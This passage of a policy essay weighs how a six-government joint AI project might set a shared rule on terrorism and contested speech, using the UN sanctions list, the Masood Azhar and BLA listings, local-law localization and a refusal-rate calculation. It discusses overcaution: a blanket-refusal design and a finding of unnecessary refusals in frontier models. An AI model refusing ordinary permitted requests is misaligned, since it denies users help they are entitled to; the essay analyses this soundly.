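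| Adopt the UN sanctions list | Writes it | Writes it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Follow the user's local law | Refuses in France and probably Saudi Arabia | Refuses in Türkiye and probably Saudi Arabia | Writes it | Draws different maps in India and China | Refuses in Saudi Arabia and China |
| Refuse every contested matter | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Report each side's position | Does not fit | Does not fit | Writes it with both terms | Can describe the dispute, but not draw a map legal in both countries | Does not fit |

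### Leaving the term undefined

A vague rule would be the quickest to agree on, and every government could present it at home as a success. But the members would learn what it meant only by using the model. Zhang and colleagues found that very different replies to the same request could sometimes pass as compliant with OpenAI's specification. France and Türkiye might likewise both confirm that the model complied with their rule, even when it did the opposite of what one of them wanted.

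The project could try to clarify the rule later. Luxi He and colleagues tested two ways of doing so on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations: rewriting ambiguous rules, and telling the interpreters how to read them. Both made a panel of interpreters noticeably more consistent. A company would benefit from that consistency, since it mainly wants predictable behavior. The members of a joint project might not, because a clearer rule would show each of them whether its reading had been rejected.

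Worked examples have the same drawback. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who admit that a principle as general as doing what is good for humanity leaves the AI to interpret it. The paper suggests combining principles with examples, much as courts combine statutes with cases. That would teach a model more than a bare definition could, but the useful examples would be cases like Haniyeh, which the members disagree about.

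### Borrowing the UN's list

The Security Council's sanctions list of al-Qaida, the Islamic State and their associates already binds all six members. If the project adopted it, the trainers would not have to decide who is a terrorist or be accused of importing American or Chinese foreign policy. But the members would be importing the Council's own politics, as the case of Masood Azhar shows.

Azhar is a Pakistani militant whom India released from prison in 1999 in exchange for 155 hostages on a hijacked airliner. He then founded Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group that fights Indian rule in Kashmir. The Security Council listed the group on October 17, 2001, but did not list Azhar until May 1, 2019, according to the UN Security Council's *Mohammed Masood Azhar Alvi* (2019). A chatbot that relied on the list during those seventeen and a half years could have refused to praise the group but agreed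 to praise its founder.

India proposed listing Masood Azhar, the head of Jaish-e-Mohammed, in 2009, and China blocked it. India tried again in 2016 with the United States, Britain and France. Firstpost's *JeM chief Masood Azhar designated as a global terrorist by UNSC* counts four bids in ten years, the last of them after a Jaish-e-Mohammed bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir, in February 2019. The sanctions committee decides by consensus, so one member can block a listing. The Assam Tribune's *Masood Azhar declared global terrorist by UN* describes China as the only one of the fifteen members still blocking this one. China used a "technical hold", which is formally only a request for more time.

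China lifted its hold after the sponsors rewrote the proposal. Dawn reported that they dropped every reference to the Kashmiri uprising, Pulwama and Pakistani institutions. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Listing of Maulana Masood Azhar* (2019) attributed the approval to the removal of "politically motivated attempts" to link Azhar with Pulwama and with what it calls the legitimate Kashmiri struggle. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Official Spokesperson's response to media query on China's lifting the hold* (2019) welcomed the result as a step in the right direction.

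This was a diplomatic success. Both governments accepted the listing, and Azhar's assets were subject to a freeze everywhere. But they agreed on the name by leaving out the conflict that had made him notorious. The Security Council's published reasons mention al-Qaida and the hijacking, but not Pulwama or Kashmir. That kind of agreement would be enough for a rule about Azhar himself, but it would not help a model decide whether to refuse a request to honor a Kashmiri fighter whom the list doesn't name.

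The roles were reversed in September 2025, when Pakistan and China proposed listing the separatist Balochistan Liberation Army and its suicide squad, the Majeed Brigade. The United States, Britain and France blocked the bid, although the United States itself designates both as terrorist groups, according to Outlook India's *US blocks Pakistan-China bid at UN to designate BLA, Majeed Brigade*. Firstpost's *Pakistan, China push to label BLA a terror group blocked* reported that the three governments saw too little evidence of a link to al-Qaida or the Islamic State. They also argued that local militant groups do not automatically qualify, however severe their attacks, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *UNSC blacklisting of BLA key to sustained regional security, counterterrorism cooperation*.

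That argument is legally sound, and it is also the main reason not to use the list as a general guide to terrorism. Diplomats designed the list for two networks, and it omits Hamas, so under this rule the chatbot would write the Haniyeh eulogy in Paris. Three of the project's six members, the United States, France and China, have permanent seats on the committee and could always block a new name. The other three, India, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia, could do so only during a temporary term on the Council.

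The developer would also have to keep the model up to date with the sanctions list. The committee removed seven entries on a single day in May 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026).

### Following the user's local law

OpenAI already does a version of this. Its *Model Spec* (2025) promises that localization in OpenAI's own consumer products will never override the document's more important principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says localization may change a reply's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Notices to users about legal omissions must also identify anything the model adds.

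For a joint project, this would settle more disagreements than any other choice. India and China could each have their own map, and France would not have to host praise of Haniyeh. Treaties work in a similar way.

The main harm would be to dissidents. The chatbot would write a petition for a user in Lyon, who could easily do without its help, but refuse to write one for a user in Riyadh, who might have nobody else to ask. The American and French governments would share responsibility for that refusal. Some members would probably also dislike the notices, since users who are told that the law forbids an answer learn that there is one.

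Following local law would also require the members to agree on which law is local. Russia and Ukraine each claim the right to make law for Simferopol, so the project would have to take a position on the border before it could decide whose speech laws applied there.

Governments may also ask for more than their laws require. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was helping to build a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. According to a person who worked on the project, the Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That would be hard to reconcile with a promise not to change the balance of facts. A company can refuse such a request more easily from a customer than from a co-owner.

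### Refusing every contested matter

A blanket refusal is appealing because it treats all the members alike. It would also be fairly easy to check, because an auditor could count how often the AI answered questions on a list of forbidden subjects.

However, any member could make a subject contested by contesting it. Suppose each government objects to a tenth of all political requests, and that their objections are independent of one another. With n members, the chatbot would refuse a share of

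1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 27% for three members and 47% for six. Real objections overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still grow with each new member. In the worked example, the chatbot would refuse all five requests. Refusals already go further than developers intend: Zhang and colleagues found unnecessary ones in every frontier model they studied.

China would be a particular problem because its regulators limit how often a model may refuse ordinary questions about the country. Türkiye's treatment of Instagram suggests it would not regard a refusal as neutral either.

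### Reporting each side's position

For the war report, this is clearly the best of the five. The chatbot could write that the UN General Assembly deplored Russia's "aggression" by 141 votes to 5 in March 2022, that India and China abstained, and that China calls the war the "Ukraine crisis". All of this is true, and probably none of the six governments would need to suppress it. A reader also learns more from it than from any one government's preferred word.

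The drafters would have to limit the rule to real disagreements. If it covered everything on which two governments differ, the model would have to present Russia's claim about the bodies in Bucha and the satellite images as equally good evidence. The drafters would also have to decide who counts as a side. If the model reported only the positions of UN members, it would leave out Taiwan's government, and if it reported only the positions of governments, it would leave out most Kashmiris.

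Returning every reasonable answer can also make a response too long. Janowicz and colleagues point out that American rules on pseudoephedrine vary by state, use and date, so a model that included them all would overwhelm the user with legal text. People use a chatbot largely because it picks out what matters to them.

The approach fails for a simpler reason with the eulogy, the invitation and the petition, where the user wants help speaking in their own voice. A eulogy that reports Israel's view of Haniyeh is no longer a eulogy, and a petition that includes the government's reply is unlikely to persuade that government. The model could write the text and add a separate note about the dispute, but France would still object to the text itself.

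### Avoiding a shared rule

The members could share a base model and train separate national versions. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) explains that governments want this because a general-purpose model may apply a dominant country's law in other countries. But separate versions would end the common refusal rule and let each government censor its own version.

They could also limit their agreement to catastrophic harms, as Forethought's draft treaty largely does. All six governments could probably accept that, but someone would still have to decide how the chatbot handles other requests, such as the one for a eulogy.
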